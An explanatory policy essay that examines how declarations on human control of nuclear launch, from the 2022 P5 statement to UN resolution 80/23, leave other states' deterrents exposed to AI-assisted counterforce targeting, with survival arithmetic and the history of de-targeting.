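# Why declarations on human control of nuclear launch do not protect other states' deterrents

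## How a nuclear deterrent survives, and what launch authority has to do with it

A nuclear deterrent consists of the nuclear forces a state relies on to make the consequences of attacking it too severe to risk. In recent years the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom have all declared that humans will keep control of decisions to use these weapons, however their armed forces come to use artificial intelligence (AI). India and Pakistan have issued similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). These human-control pledges limit how a state fires its own weapons, though people often cite them as reassurance about AI and nuclear weapons in general. A deterrent also depends on whether its weapons would survive an attack, and the pledges do very little to protect them from one.

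### Surviving the first attack

A state with 100 missiles deters its rival very little if the rival is confident of destroying all of them in a single attack. The rival is deterred by the retaliation the state could still carry out after the rival's best attempt to disarm it, which strategists call a second strike. They call an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces, or on the command system behind them, counterforce. The term applies whatever weapon is used, so a strike by a cruise missile with an ordinary explosive warhead can also be counterforce.

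*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, published in International Security in 2017 by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, sets out the three main ways states have protected their nuclear forces. They harden them by putting missiles in reinforced silos, conceal them by moving and hiding them, and build a lot of them. Hardening has lost much of its value. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. States therefore rely more on concealment, above all for submarines and mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry and fire missiles.

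A state with nuclear weapons is not necessarily able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Austin Long (2026) writes in *History, Strategy, and Technology* that the Soviet strategic force of 1962 was small and "woefully inadequate" in survivability. By the end of the decade, it was far larger and much harder to destroy.

### Who gives the order

Launch authority is the power to order the use of a state's own nuclear weapons, and the procedure for doing so. In the United States it belongs to the president alone, under a policy that the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. The president may consult military advisers, but once the president decides, they must transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

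The launch decision is one part of nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state warns of attack, decides whether to launch and sends the orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of perhaps 250 separate systems in the American version, on the ground, in the air and in space. Specialists usually divide the work into five functions, which Long describes in a paper within the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026): situation monitoring (warning and intelligence), decision-making, planning (choosing targets and preparing options), force management (maintenance, logistics and readiness) and force direction (sending out the orders). AI could be used in any of them, but a human-control pledge mainly covers decision-making.

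A state's own second strike depends on launch authority because someone must be alive and in contact with its forces to order it. Missiles that survive an attack are no use if the attack has killed the leadership or cut communications. The United States therefore keeps a flying command post for the president and other aircraft that relay orders to submarines. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that would enable a launch without further action from leaders once they had switched it on and certain conditions held. Long attributes this to Soviet leaders having no clear line of succession and little trust in their officers, and he thinks a government in the same position today might find an AI substitute attractive. Human-control pledges address the danger that a government will hand the launch decision to AI, since a state that makes one promises that no machine will decide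 to fire that state's weapons.

### The steps of a counterforce attack

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must do a lot of work before anyone orders a strike. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides attacks on fleeting targets into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. AI already helps with most of them in conventional war. The best-documented example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, a software platform from Palantir that American forces used in the war with Iran, which began in February 2026.

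To **find** a launcher, someone has to spot it in an image, and there are far more images than people can look at. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. So computer-vision models check the images first and draw a box around anything of interest.

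To **fix** it, staff confirm that the object is a launcher and locate it precisely enough to shoot at. They combine pictures with radar, intercepted signals and any other available data. Maven's founding director recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time just gathering the data. By 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command was drawing on 179 sources.

To **track** a mobile launcher, sensors must follow it until a weapon can reach it. If they lose it, the staff must go back to fixing its position, and perhaps to finding it, so the launcher has its best chance of escaping at this step. A former Maven technology chief says that large language models can take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time, which could make a launcher easier to track if its crew has regular habits.

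To **target** it, staff choose a weapon, check the legal and operational restrictions and obtain approval. Maven ranks the available aircraft and missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel.

To **engage** the target, a commander orders the attack and the order goes to whoever operates the weapon. Maven lets the user issue the order from the same screen. In a nuclear attack, AI might also reassign weapons as the attack unfolds, such as by finding a replacement for a missile that fails at launch. Long considers this among the riskier possible uses, even with a president's authorization.

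Sensors observe the target again to **assess** the result. Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

The gain in speed is large. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and that in earlier exercises a cell of about 20 people matched a 2003 Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. It is harder to judge how far such gains carry over to well-hidden nuclear launchers.

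The simplest human-control pledges cover only one step in this sequence, the order to attack, and only when the weapon is nuclear. They do not apply if the attacker uses conventional missiles. Some declarations also cover the information behind the order, but only by requiring that a human stay involved.

This gap matters because modern accuracy lets an attacker destroy some nuclear forces with conventional weapons, as Lieber and Press point out. Even a large nuclear attack might need conventional weapons. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* considers an American attempt to disarm China and concludes that the United States, with half its deployed arsenal held back against Russia, would have to use conventional cruise missiles as well as nuclear weapons. It also expresses doubt that the attempt would work, because the cruise missiles could not reach silos deep inland and the United States might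 already have used many of them. American planners use the phrase "left of launch" for stopping an enemy's missiles before they fly. The New Republic describes how the phrase came to cover sabotage and cyberattack as well as air and missile strikes, none of which requires the use of a nuclear weapon.

The pledges also don't cover most of the Pentagon's AI work. That work goes into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, while AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat", according to Scharre and Depp (2026) in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. This is much less reassuring to a government whose own missiles the intelligence analysts might be looking for than to someone worried about a machine launching American missiles. Long notes that the United States already uses machine-sorted satellite images in both nuclear and non-nuclear targeting.

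### The arithmetic of survival

A very simple model shows what is at stake in the search. Take 100 launchers. Let *f* be the chance that the attacker finds a given launcher and holds on to it long enough to shoot, and let *k* be the chance that the attack destroys a launcher once found. Each launcher is lost with probability *fk*, so the expected number of survivors is

100(1 − *fk*).

With *f* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.9, the product is 0.27 and 73 launchers survive. If better search raises *f* to 0.9 but the attacker's weapons are no better, so *k* is unchanged, the product is 0.81 and 19 survive.

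Both *f* and *k* combine several steps. An attacker has to find, fix and track a launcher before it counts as found, so *f* is roughly the product of three chances. If each is about two in three, *f* is 0.3. For *f* to reach 0.9, each has to be above 96 percent. This is one reason to be careful about claims that better sensors have made hiding impossible, since a launcher that can reliably break the track is fairly safe even from an attacker who finds and fixes it every time. Checking for damage raises *k*. If a single shot destroys a launcher 70 percent of the time, and the attacker can see a miss and shoot again with the same odds, *k* is 0.91.

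This sort of calculation usually assumes that every launcher has the same *f* and *k*, and that what happens to one has no bearing on the others. The average of 19 survivors does not depend on the second assumption, but the spread around it does. If the launchers are independent, an attacker with *f* and *k* both at 0.9 has less than a one in a billion chance of destroying all 100. Suppose instead that the whole search depends on one broken code, which reveals either every launcher or none, and that the weapons either all work or all fail. The average is still 19, but there is an 81 percent chance that nothing survives and a 19 percent chance that everything does. An attacker who relies on one software system to search for the entire force may be closer to the second case than to the first, and neither side could be sure of this beforehand.

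Analysts disagree about whether 19 launchers are enough to deter. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, which uses a similar but more detailed model, estimates that an American strike in the 2030s could leave China at most 22 mobile launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads, even with its force on high alert. Thirty warheads would devastate American cities, but they are few enough that advocates of missile defence hope to stop them. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes optimists who hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. If they are right, a fall from 73 launchers to 19 matters less than it seems to. But a government that expects three quarters fewer of its launchers to survive is unlikely to take much comfort from this, and the Federation of American Scientists' report warns that such a government may feel pressed to use its weapons before it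 loses them.

A promise that a human rather than a computer will give the launch order changes neither *f* nor *k*. The attacker's sensors and analysts, and the defender's skill at hiding its launchers, determine *f*. The accuracy and flight time of the attacker's weapons, and the toughness of the target, determine *k*.

A human may be less likely than a machine to give the launch order at all. If *q* is the chance that the order comes, the expected number of survivors becomes 100(1 − *qfk*). A pledge might well lower *q* when the warning is false or the crisis still has a way out. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable made a similar point, that slow human decisions leave time to de-escalate. So the pledges have some value for other states. But a second strike is meant for the case where a rival's leader has decided to attack. In that case *q* is 1, and the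 expected number of survivors is again 73 or 19.

### The test strike

A hypothetical attack, the "test strike", can help show what any given text about AI and nuclear weapons would prevent. AI locates another state's launchers, officers check the result, and a leader orders the attack. In one version the leader uses nuclear weapons, and in the other, conventional ones.

The test strike deliberately assumes that human control works well. Critics of AI targeting worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment, and Klare quotes a researcher's concern that human approval could become "a mere formality". In the test strike, the officers have time, know their job and reject the machine's errors. This does not help the state under attack, because an officer who spots a decoy frees a missile for the attacker to use on a real launcher.

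Three questions then apply to each text:

1. Whose weapons does it govern?
2. Which act does it govern?
3. Would the test strike breach it?

In its plainest form, a pledge governs a state's decision to use its own nuclear weapons. The nuclear version of the test strike complies because a human made that decision, and the conventional version falls outside the pledge. Adopting the Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" would not help. Under that definition, a weapon must require a human operator to select and authorize specific targets, and the test strike can meet that standard too.

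The human-control pledges are political declarations, which state policy or intent. They create no duty under international law, so a later government can drop them without breaking it. A treaty binds the states that join it, usually after each has ratified it at home, and can define its terms, provide for inspection and set conditions for leaving. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the principle behind the pledges necessary but insufficient, and criticizes its lack of agreed definitions and accountability mechanisms. He would like the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally, ideally in a binding agreement, to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a treaty would be harder to abandon than a declaration, but if it covered only that decision, the test strike would still comply with it.

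## The January 2022 statement by the five nuclear-weapon states

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Diplomats often call them the P5, because they are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. On 3 January 2022 their leaders issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races. Its five short paragraphs do not mention AI or whether a human or a machine should decide to launch, so it is a mistake to cite the statement as a P5 pledge on AI. One sentence does sound as if it protects other states' deterrents, because in it the leaders reaffirm that none of their nuclear weapons "are targeted at each other or at any other State".

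### What the leaders agreed

The American copy of the statement and the English text from China's state news agency differ only in how they list the countries (Biden, *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members*, 2022; Xinhua, *Joint statement of the leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States*, 2022).

In the first paragraph, the leaders describe their "foremost responsibilities" as avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states and reducing strategic risks. "Nuclear-weapon states" here means only the five, so the sentence does not cover a war between one of them and North Korea, for example.

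The second paragraph contains the best-known line, "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had declared the same thing in 1985, and Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin revived it in June 2021, according to the journalist John Gittings (2022) in *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*. The leaders add that nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war". This passage is the most useful for a government that fears a surprise nuclear attack on its missiles to quote, but it does not promise that the five states will never use nuclear weapons first. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) commentary on the statement notes that NATO had kept the option of first use for 70 years. An attacker can also always describe a pre-emptive strike as defensive.

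In the third paragraph, the five states recommit to their existing agreements and to Article VI of the NPT, which obliges them to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Gittings finds the wording stronger than that of the five foreign ministers in 2020, who left out ending the arms race "at an early date". Smaller arsenals would leave an attacker with fewer warheads for counterforce, but the paragraph contains no numbers.

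The fourth paragraph contains the sentence on targeting and another on safeguards, in which the five states say they will maintain and strengthen "national measures to prevent unauthorized or unintended use of nuclear weapons". In the fifth, they say they want to avoid military confrontations, prevent an arms race and work towards disarmament with "undiminished security for all". A state worried about its deterrent could appeal to that phrase too, though it does not prohibit any specific act.

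### How the mistake may arise

The sentence on safeguards is one likely reason that readers who already have AI in mind find a promise about it in the statement. An unauthorized launch is one that nobody with launch authority has ordered, and an unintended launch might come from a technical fault. A machine that fired a missile without a human order could fit both descriptions.

The promise to prevent unauthorized launches is much older than concerns about AI, and broader. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command who had served in the US Strategic Air Command, describes some of the safeguards in *A Rebuttal of the U.S. Statement on the Alert Status* (2007). American missile crews take codes from a safe, compare them with the codes in the launch order, and turn two keys in unison. Measures like these guard against a rogue officer or a forged order, whether or not the system uses AI.

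The sentence is also compatible with launch by a machine, which a human-control pledge forbids. If a government deliberately gave a machine the power to launch, as Soviet leaders came close to doing with Perimetr, a launch by that machine would be neither unauthorized nor, in the government's eyes, unintended.

Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, welcomed the joint statement on the day it appeared. In *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement* (2022), they urged the leaders to follow it with stronger safeguards against "unauthorized, inadvertent or mistaken use". They did not mention AI either.

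The other likely source is a mix-up with a July 2022 working paper, in which France, the United Kingdom and the United States did make a joint human-control pledge. Both texts came out that year as part of preparations for the same NPT conference, but China and Russia did not join the working paper.

The five have each endorsed human control separately, but it is unclear how far they mean the same thing by it, according to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of their views. Negotiating a joint text might have forced them to settle this. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) reports that they had still not clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight. They could try to do so in their regular talks, which the United Kingdom began chairing in September 2025. It had convened two meetings by that December,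 covering nuclear doctrines and perceptions of strategic risk, according to a British report in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

### The history of de-targeting

The sentence on targeting refers to "previous statements on de-targeting", so its meaning depends on them. De-targeting means not keeping the coordinates of another state's targets loaded in missiles during peacetime. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced it in the *Moscow Declaration* (1994, Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States). They said they would direct the de-targeting of the strategic missiles under their command by 30 May 1994, so that their countries would no longer operate nuclear forces, "day-to-day, in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". The phrase "day-to-day" limits the pledge to routine peacetime operations.

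Britain signed a similar declaration with Russia in February 1994, and China and Russia made one later that year. In May 1997 Yeltsin surprised a NATO gathering in Paris by announcing that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at the alliance's members. His aides quickly corrected him, saying Russia would stop aiming the missiles at those countries, which the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting Pledge* calls "a less ambitious measure".

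The United States and China followed in June 1998, when Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that they would not target the strategic nuclear weapons under their control at each other, according to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). Howard Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* reports that China had resisted de-targeting unless the United States also promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Clinton refused, and China accepted de-targeting alone. *Mutual Detargeting News*, a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports that ten days after the announcement the Pentagon said nobody had yet worked out any details. The Pentagon also said that American forces had not been aimed at any country since 1994, which means the announcement required no change in American targeting.

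The five states made de-targeting a joint position at the NPT review conference on 1 May 2000, when their ambassadors, de La Fortelle, Sha and colleagues (2000), declared in their *Letter dated 1 May 2000* that none of their nuclear weapons were "targeted at any State". This went further than the earlier declarations, which covered only strategic weapons and only the states making the declarations. The disarmament analyst Rebecca Johnson (2000), in *Equivocal Commitments*, judged it the only new item in a statement of 23 paragraphs. The leaders reaffirmed it in 2022, again in the present tense. They described how their weapons were targeted at the time and made no promise about how they would be targeted in a crisis.

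### Inside the guidance computer

A ballistic missile steers itself towards a point that its guidance computer holds at launch. De-targeting removes or replaces that point while the missile waits. FAS's *Mutual Detargeting* describes two ways American technicians did this. They left the Trident and Peacekeeper missiles with no targeting information. The older Minuteman III needs a constant reference to keep its guidance system aligned, so they set it to a patch of open ocean. Russia put its missiles on what its military calls a "zero flight plan".

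*Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, Blair's 1997 testimony to a congressional subcommittee, gives the most detailed account of how quickly detargeting can be undone. Russian missiles kept their wartime targets in memory. From command posts around Moscow, the General Staff could send a single order over a computer network called Signal-A and re-aim every silo-based missile at the United States in ten seconds. The United States could re-aim its missiles at Russia just as fast.

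Even those ten seconds may not lengthen a launch. To fire, an American crew enters the number of a war plan, which selects each missile's stored target file and trajectory. Blair wrote in 2007 that de-targeting did not lengthen the procedure by even one second, because crews had to enter the number before 1994 as well. The whole sequence in the Minuteman fields takes one or two minutes.

Other accounts are vaguer or suggest that re-aiming takes longer. FAS's *Defense Department Report, Tuesday, May 31* (1994) records the Pentagon's spokeswoman saying only that missiles could be re-aimed "fairly quickly". In The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting*, the Russian defence journalist Pavel Felgenhauer thought the Minutemen would take a while. He also suspected that Russian missiles had always received their targets along with the launch signal, in which case Russia had very little to de-target.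 Blair's account explains each step, but it covers the missiles of the 1990s, some of which both countries have since retired. The 2022 statement gives no details of how the five states set their missiles now. Whether re-aiming takes ten seconds or ten minutes hardly matters for a deterrent's survival, because a state planning a first strike chooses when to begin.

Other states also cannot check where the missiles are targeted. A target is stored as a few numbers in a computer's memory, which a satellite picture of a silo cannot show. An inspector allowed to read the memory would learn only what it held at that moment. The 1994 agreement did not provide for verification, and Blair told Congress that nobody outside Russia knew for sure what Russia had done.

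This became a political issue in Washington because Clinton so often told voters that no Russian missiles were pointed at American children. Representative Curt Weldon, who thought such assurances were undermining support for defence spending, counted 130 times that Clinton had said it. In a House debate reproduced in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), Weldon said the Pentagon had already reported to Congress that it could not verify the claim. His opponent in the debate, Ronald Dellums, agreed on the substance and objected only to the drafting of Weldon's amendment.

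Removing the warheads, the step Yeltsin seemed to announce in Paris, would by contrast take weeks to reverse, and surveillance satellites would detect it, according to *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997).

### What de-targeting leaves in place

War planning went on as before. In November 1997, more than three years after de-targeting took effect, Blair and colleagues wrote that both militaries still planned to answer a first strike by attacking the full range of the other side's military targets, including all its nuclear installations. They pointed out that planning for this is almost the same as planning a first strike. That same month, Clinton gave his military new, highly classified guidelines on targeting nuclear weapons (Nautilus Institute, 2015). In London, a defence minister told Parliament that the declaration with Russia would "not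 affect our planned warhead deployment" (Hansard, *HC Deb 28 February 1994 vol 238 c589W*, 1994).

States use satellites, intercepts and analysts to keep the target lists in their war plans up to date. None of the de-targeting declarations restricts any of these. A state could comply with every declaration while using AI to search every image it collects for another state's missiles.

De-targeting is nearly irrelevant to mobile launchers in the field. Once a launcher has moved, an attacker has to locate it again and load new coordinates, whether or not the missile was de-targeted. Stored coordinates are useful against silos and against mobile launchers parked in garages, because those locations are fixed. In 1997 Russia could hide only one or two regiments of its truck-mounted missiles in the field at a time and kept the other 40 or so parked, according to Blair and colleagues. De-targeting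 removed the garages' coordinates from the opposing missiles' current settings, but they could be restored as quickly as any others.

The statement also covers only nuclear weapons, so a state can keep a conventional cruise missile permanently aimed at another state's missile base, or prepare a cyberattack on its command system, without contradicting it.

### The test strike

The statement concerns the five states' own nuclear weapons. It restricts two acts, letting a weapon go off without authority or intent and keeping one aimed at another state.

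The conventional version of the test strike involves neither act. At most it conflicts with the general aim of avoiding war, most clearly if the victim is also one of the five. The nuclear version is harder to reconcile with the statement. The launch is authorized and intended, so it is consistent with the sentence on safeguards. But once the crew loads the coordinates, the weapon is targeted at a state, and the sentence on targeting is no longer true. A strict reader could call this a breach, though it would begin perhaps a minute before launch, inside a computer that the victim cannot see.

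A better objection to the nuclear version is that it starts a war that the leaders said "must never be fought". Having an officer carefully check the AI's results would not answer that objection. But this principle concerns nuclear war in general and does not make the launchers harder to find beforehand.

### The case for the statement

Supporters of de-targeting value it mainly as protection against accidents. Johnson reports that the 2000 declaration was welcomed because a missile launched by accident or without authorization would no longer destroy a city. Felgenhauer agreed that de-targeting made accidental war less likely, but thought it did nothing about deliberate war.

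The protection de-targeting gives depends on the kind of accident and on whose missile it is. Blair told Congress that an American missile launched by mistake would land in the ocean, while a Russian one would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, which might be Chicago or a silo in Montana. If he was right, de-targeting protected Russians from American accidents but did not protect Americans from Russian ones. It protects nobody if a leader orders a launch because of a false alarm, since the order itself gives the missiles their targets. This nearly became a practical question in January 1995, eight months after de-targeting took effect, when Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian research rocket and officers activated Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Clinton's claim, quoted by Diamond, that the agreement with China would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental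 launch was too strong, because de-targeting can change where a missile lands but does not make a launch less likely.

There is also a political case for the statement. The leaders of all five states had never before issued such a statement on avoiding an arms race and not targeting one another, according to Global Issues' *UN chief ‘encouraged’ by first joint statement from key nuclear armed States* (2022). Moniz and Nunn thought it gave the five a foundation for further work on reducing nuclear risks. According to a commentary that Gittings quotes, some British and French officials had privately resisted the line about nuclear war because they feared pressure to change their policies, which suggests that they thought it could have consequences. Others in the same governments objected that the line would change nothing. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and SIPRI's yearbook contrasts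 the invasion with the statement. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, so the invasion did not start the war between nuclear-weapon states that the leaders had promised to try to avoid.

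## The 2022 NPT working paper and the texts that followed it

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the promise of human control that people often credit to all five signatories of the joint statement. They made it nearly seven months after that statement, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a three-page working paper for the NPT review conference that opened in New York on 1 August. A working paper commits only the states that submit it, and only politically, unless the conference includes its wording in an agreed outcome.

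In paragraph 5(vii) the three governments undertake to "maintain human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing ...". They do not mention AI anywhere in the paper, so the clause applies equally to older automation of the kind the Soviet Union built into Perimetr. Diplomats have since reasonably treated it as a pledge about AI and reused its wording several times. For other states' deterrents, the most important word is "informing", because intelligence about where a rival keeps its missiles informs any decision to attack them.

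### Who signed, and what the conference did

Russia could hardly have signed the paper, because in its opening paragraph the three condemn Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression" against Ukraine and tell it to stop its nuclear threats. China did not sign either, and parts of the paper would have been awkward for it. The three ask other states to stop producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in warheads, and to publish their plans for modernizing their arsenals. More than three years later they were still complaining that one nuclear-weapon state, plainly China, had not declared a halt to fissile material production. The missing signatures therefore show very little about what Russia and China thought of human control.

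The three governments offered paragraph 5 as a list of measures that the conference "could endorse". The NPT Review Conference's *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022), issued on the last day, expressed grave concern about military activity around Ukraine's nuclear power plants, especially Zaporizhzhia, and about Ukraine's loss of control over them. Russia blocked consensus over the Zaporizhzhia wording, as the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* notes. The conference therefore never had the chance to endorse the list, and the human-control clause remained a promise by the three governments alone.

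### Reading paragraph 5(vii)

The decisions are the three governments' own. "Sovereign" emphasizes that each speaks for its own arsenal and gives no outside body a say in it. "Employment" is the military term for use, and decisions "concerning" use would naturally include decisions to hold fire or stop an attack already under way. If a French president considers firing at a Russian missile base, the clause covers the president's decision but does not protect the base.

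The word "informing" makes the clause broader than a promise that a human will decide whether to launch. Long divides nuclear command and control into five functions, and "informing" covers situation monitoring and probably planning. "Executing" adds force direction, which includes both the sending of the order and the crews who carry it out. The clause presumably excludes maintenance and logistics, unless something in them becomes critical to a decision.

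"Critical" is the hardest word to apply. Suppose a program searches a million satellite images for mobile launchers and passes only 400 to analysts. The analysts' judgment of those 400 looks critical to any decision that follows, but it is unclear whether discarding the other 999,600 is also a critical action. If it is, a human must control that step too, perhaps by setting the search criteria and checking a sample, since nobody could look at every image. Otherwise, the program may do it alone. The three governments supply no test for which actions are critical, so each can decide for itself.

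The 2022 working paper promises both human "control" and "involvement". Involvement alone would be a very weak standard, because a clerk who forwards a file is involved. Control suggests that someone can change the result or stop the process. Neither word implies that humans must do the work themselves or spend any particular amount of time on it.

Finally, the three promise to "maintain" this control, "consistent with long-standing policy". They evidently believed in July 2022 that they already met the standard, so the clause is not a promise to give anything up. American practice since then fits that reading. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, called AI "integral" to its mission because it helps to analyse and interpret "vast data streams", as Daryl Kimball reports in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the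 Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Five months earlier, Washington had joined Paris and London in restating the clause. Unless the command is ignoring its own government's policy, American officials must think that AI can do much of the work of informing decisions as long as people stay in control of it.

Other paragraphs may offer more reassurance to a government worried about its deterrent, but each has limits. In paragraph 4, the three states say that the use of nuclear weapons should be considered only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence" and in accordance with the UN Charter. An unprovoked nuclear strike on another state's missiles would contradict that, even if people had reviewed the target list. But an attacker can claim self-defence as easily as it can claim the "defensive purposes" of the joint statement, and the condition does not apply to conventional strikes. The three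 states also repeat the de-targeting pledge, this time only for other states' "territory", which on a literal reading excludes a submarine on the high seas. They also reaffirm their security assurances, which are promises about what they will not do to another state or will do to defend it, but they give these only to NPT members without nuclear weapons, so no state with its own nuclear deterrent receives one.

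### Whether "informing" reaches the search for missiles

There is a good argument that paragraph 5(vii) already regulates AI targeting. A president who orders an attack on 100 launchers relies on a list of their locations, so whatever produced the list was critical to informing the decision. Kimball worries that faster systems will weaken human oversight of both war plans and the final decision, and he treats the two as parts of one problem. If he is right, the paragraph applies to AI targeting as well as to launch orders.

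If the argument succeeds, the attacker must keep people in control of the search, but it can still search just as much, use equally good software and keep every launcher on the list. In the test strike, officers check what the AI has found before a leader decides, so the attack still meets that requirement.

Human control could even make the attack more effective. In the example of 100 launchers, suppose that the attacker's software finds 90 of them but also flags 30 decoys. The attacker has 100 missiles, each with a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. If it fires at 100 of the 120 objects at random, it will hit about 75 real launchers and destroy 67 or 68, so 32 or 33 will survive. If officers first remove all the decoys, the attacker can fire at all 90 real launchers and destroy 81, so only 19 will survive, 13 or 14 fewer than without the human check.

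The check also takes time, which is the best argument that the clause protects anyone's missiles. If one launcher in nine escapes while the officers deliberate, the attacker destroys 72 and 28 survive. That is better for the defender than 19 survivors, but still worse than with no check. The check helps the defender only if it lets more than one launcher in six escape.

In that case the attacker would prefer to skip the check, and the promise would make a difference if the attacker kept it. But the attacker can also shorten the delay by assigning more officers, showing them clearer pictures or keeping a sensor on each launcher while they decide. Maven's results in American exercises suggest how much shorter the delay could become. These measures are all consistent with paragraph 5(vii), which sets no minimum time.

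The clause also covers only decisions about nuclear weapons. An analyst who confirms a launcher's position may not know whether a nuclear or a conventional missile will be fired at it. If nuclear planners use the analyst's list of launchers, the clause arguably requires human control over making that list. But it does not cover a decision to fire conventional missiles at the same launchers. In principle, a state could let a machine choose and attack another state's nuclear missiles with conventional weapons without breaking this promise, although other national rules might forbid it. Nuclear and conventional planning are also moving closer together. In October 2024, the previous American nuclear commander spoke, in a passage Kimball quotes, of AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities".

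The word "informing" is much more useful against false alarms than for protecting other states' deterrents. A state that keeps people in control of its early-warning systems has someone who can question a report of incoming missiles before it reaches the leader.

### The clause in American policy and at Seoul

The Biden administration reused the clause within three months, in its main statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. The review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the same critical actions, but referred to the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". This confirms that the decisions at issue are the president's, and that they include decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as to start.

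In February 2023 the State Department tried to make the clause an international standard. It published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of good practices for other governments to endorse, and included the wording of paragraph 5(vii) almost unchanged. The version it opened for endorsement that November omitted the nuclear clause. More than 50 states have joined that later version, but the clause would have meant little for most of them because they have no nuclear weapons.

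The text that remained in November applies to military AI in general, including conventional targeting. Governments that endorse it agree, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. A state could do all this with a system for finding another state's launchers, and the other state would have reason to fear that system because it was well tested and its users were well trained.

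The nuclear clause appeared again in the "Blueprint for Action", the outcome document of an international summit on military AI held in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 states endorsed the blueprint, which kept the working paper's formula and added that it was without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. The addition presumably reassured governments that did not want to seem to approve of nuclear weapons that are under human control. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint, and neither did Russia. Most of the states that did endorse it have no nuclear weapons, so they were again promising to control decisions they will never have to make.

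Congress used narrower wording in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024. The act made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and it named how the weapons function, how orders are verified, and the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The last of these corresponds to "executing". Congress did not include "informing", so the argument for extending the clause to the search for missiles does not apply to this provision. A president can drop a policy document more easily than a statute, but this part of the act is a statement of policy and carries no penalty.

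Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in 2023 that came closer to addressing targeting. It would have denied federal money for any autonomous system that launched nuclear weapons, or selected targets for them, without "meaningful human control". Congress did not pass the bill, which would have allowed the test strike anyway because humans have meaningful control in it.

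### The General Assembly resolution of 2025

In October 2025 Mexico presented a draft resolution on the subject to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Its delegate assured the other delegations that the draft proposed no new mechanism or process, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025).

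The full UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) on 1 December as resolution 80/23. The resolution demands that humans keep "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming this, and confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, even when they use the word "demand".

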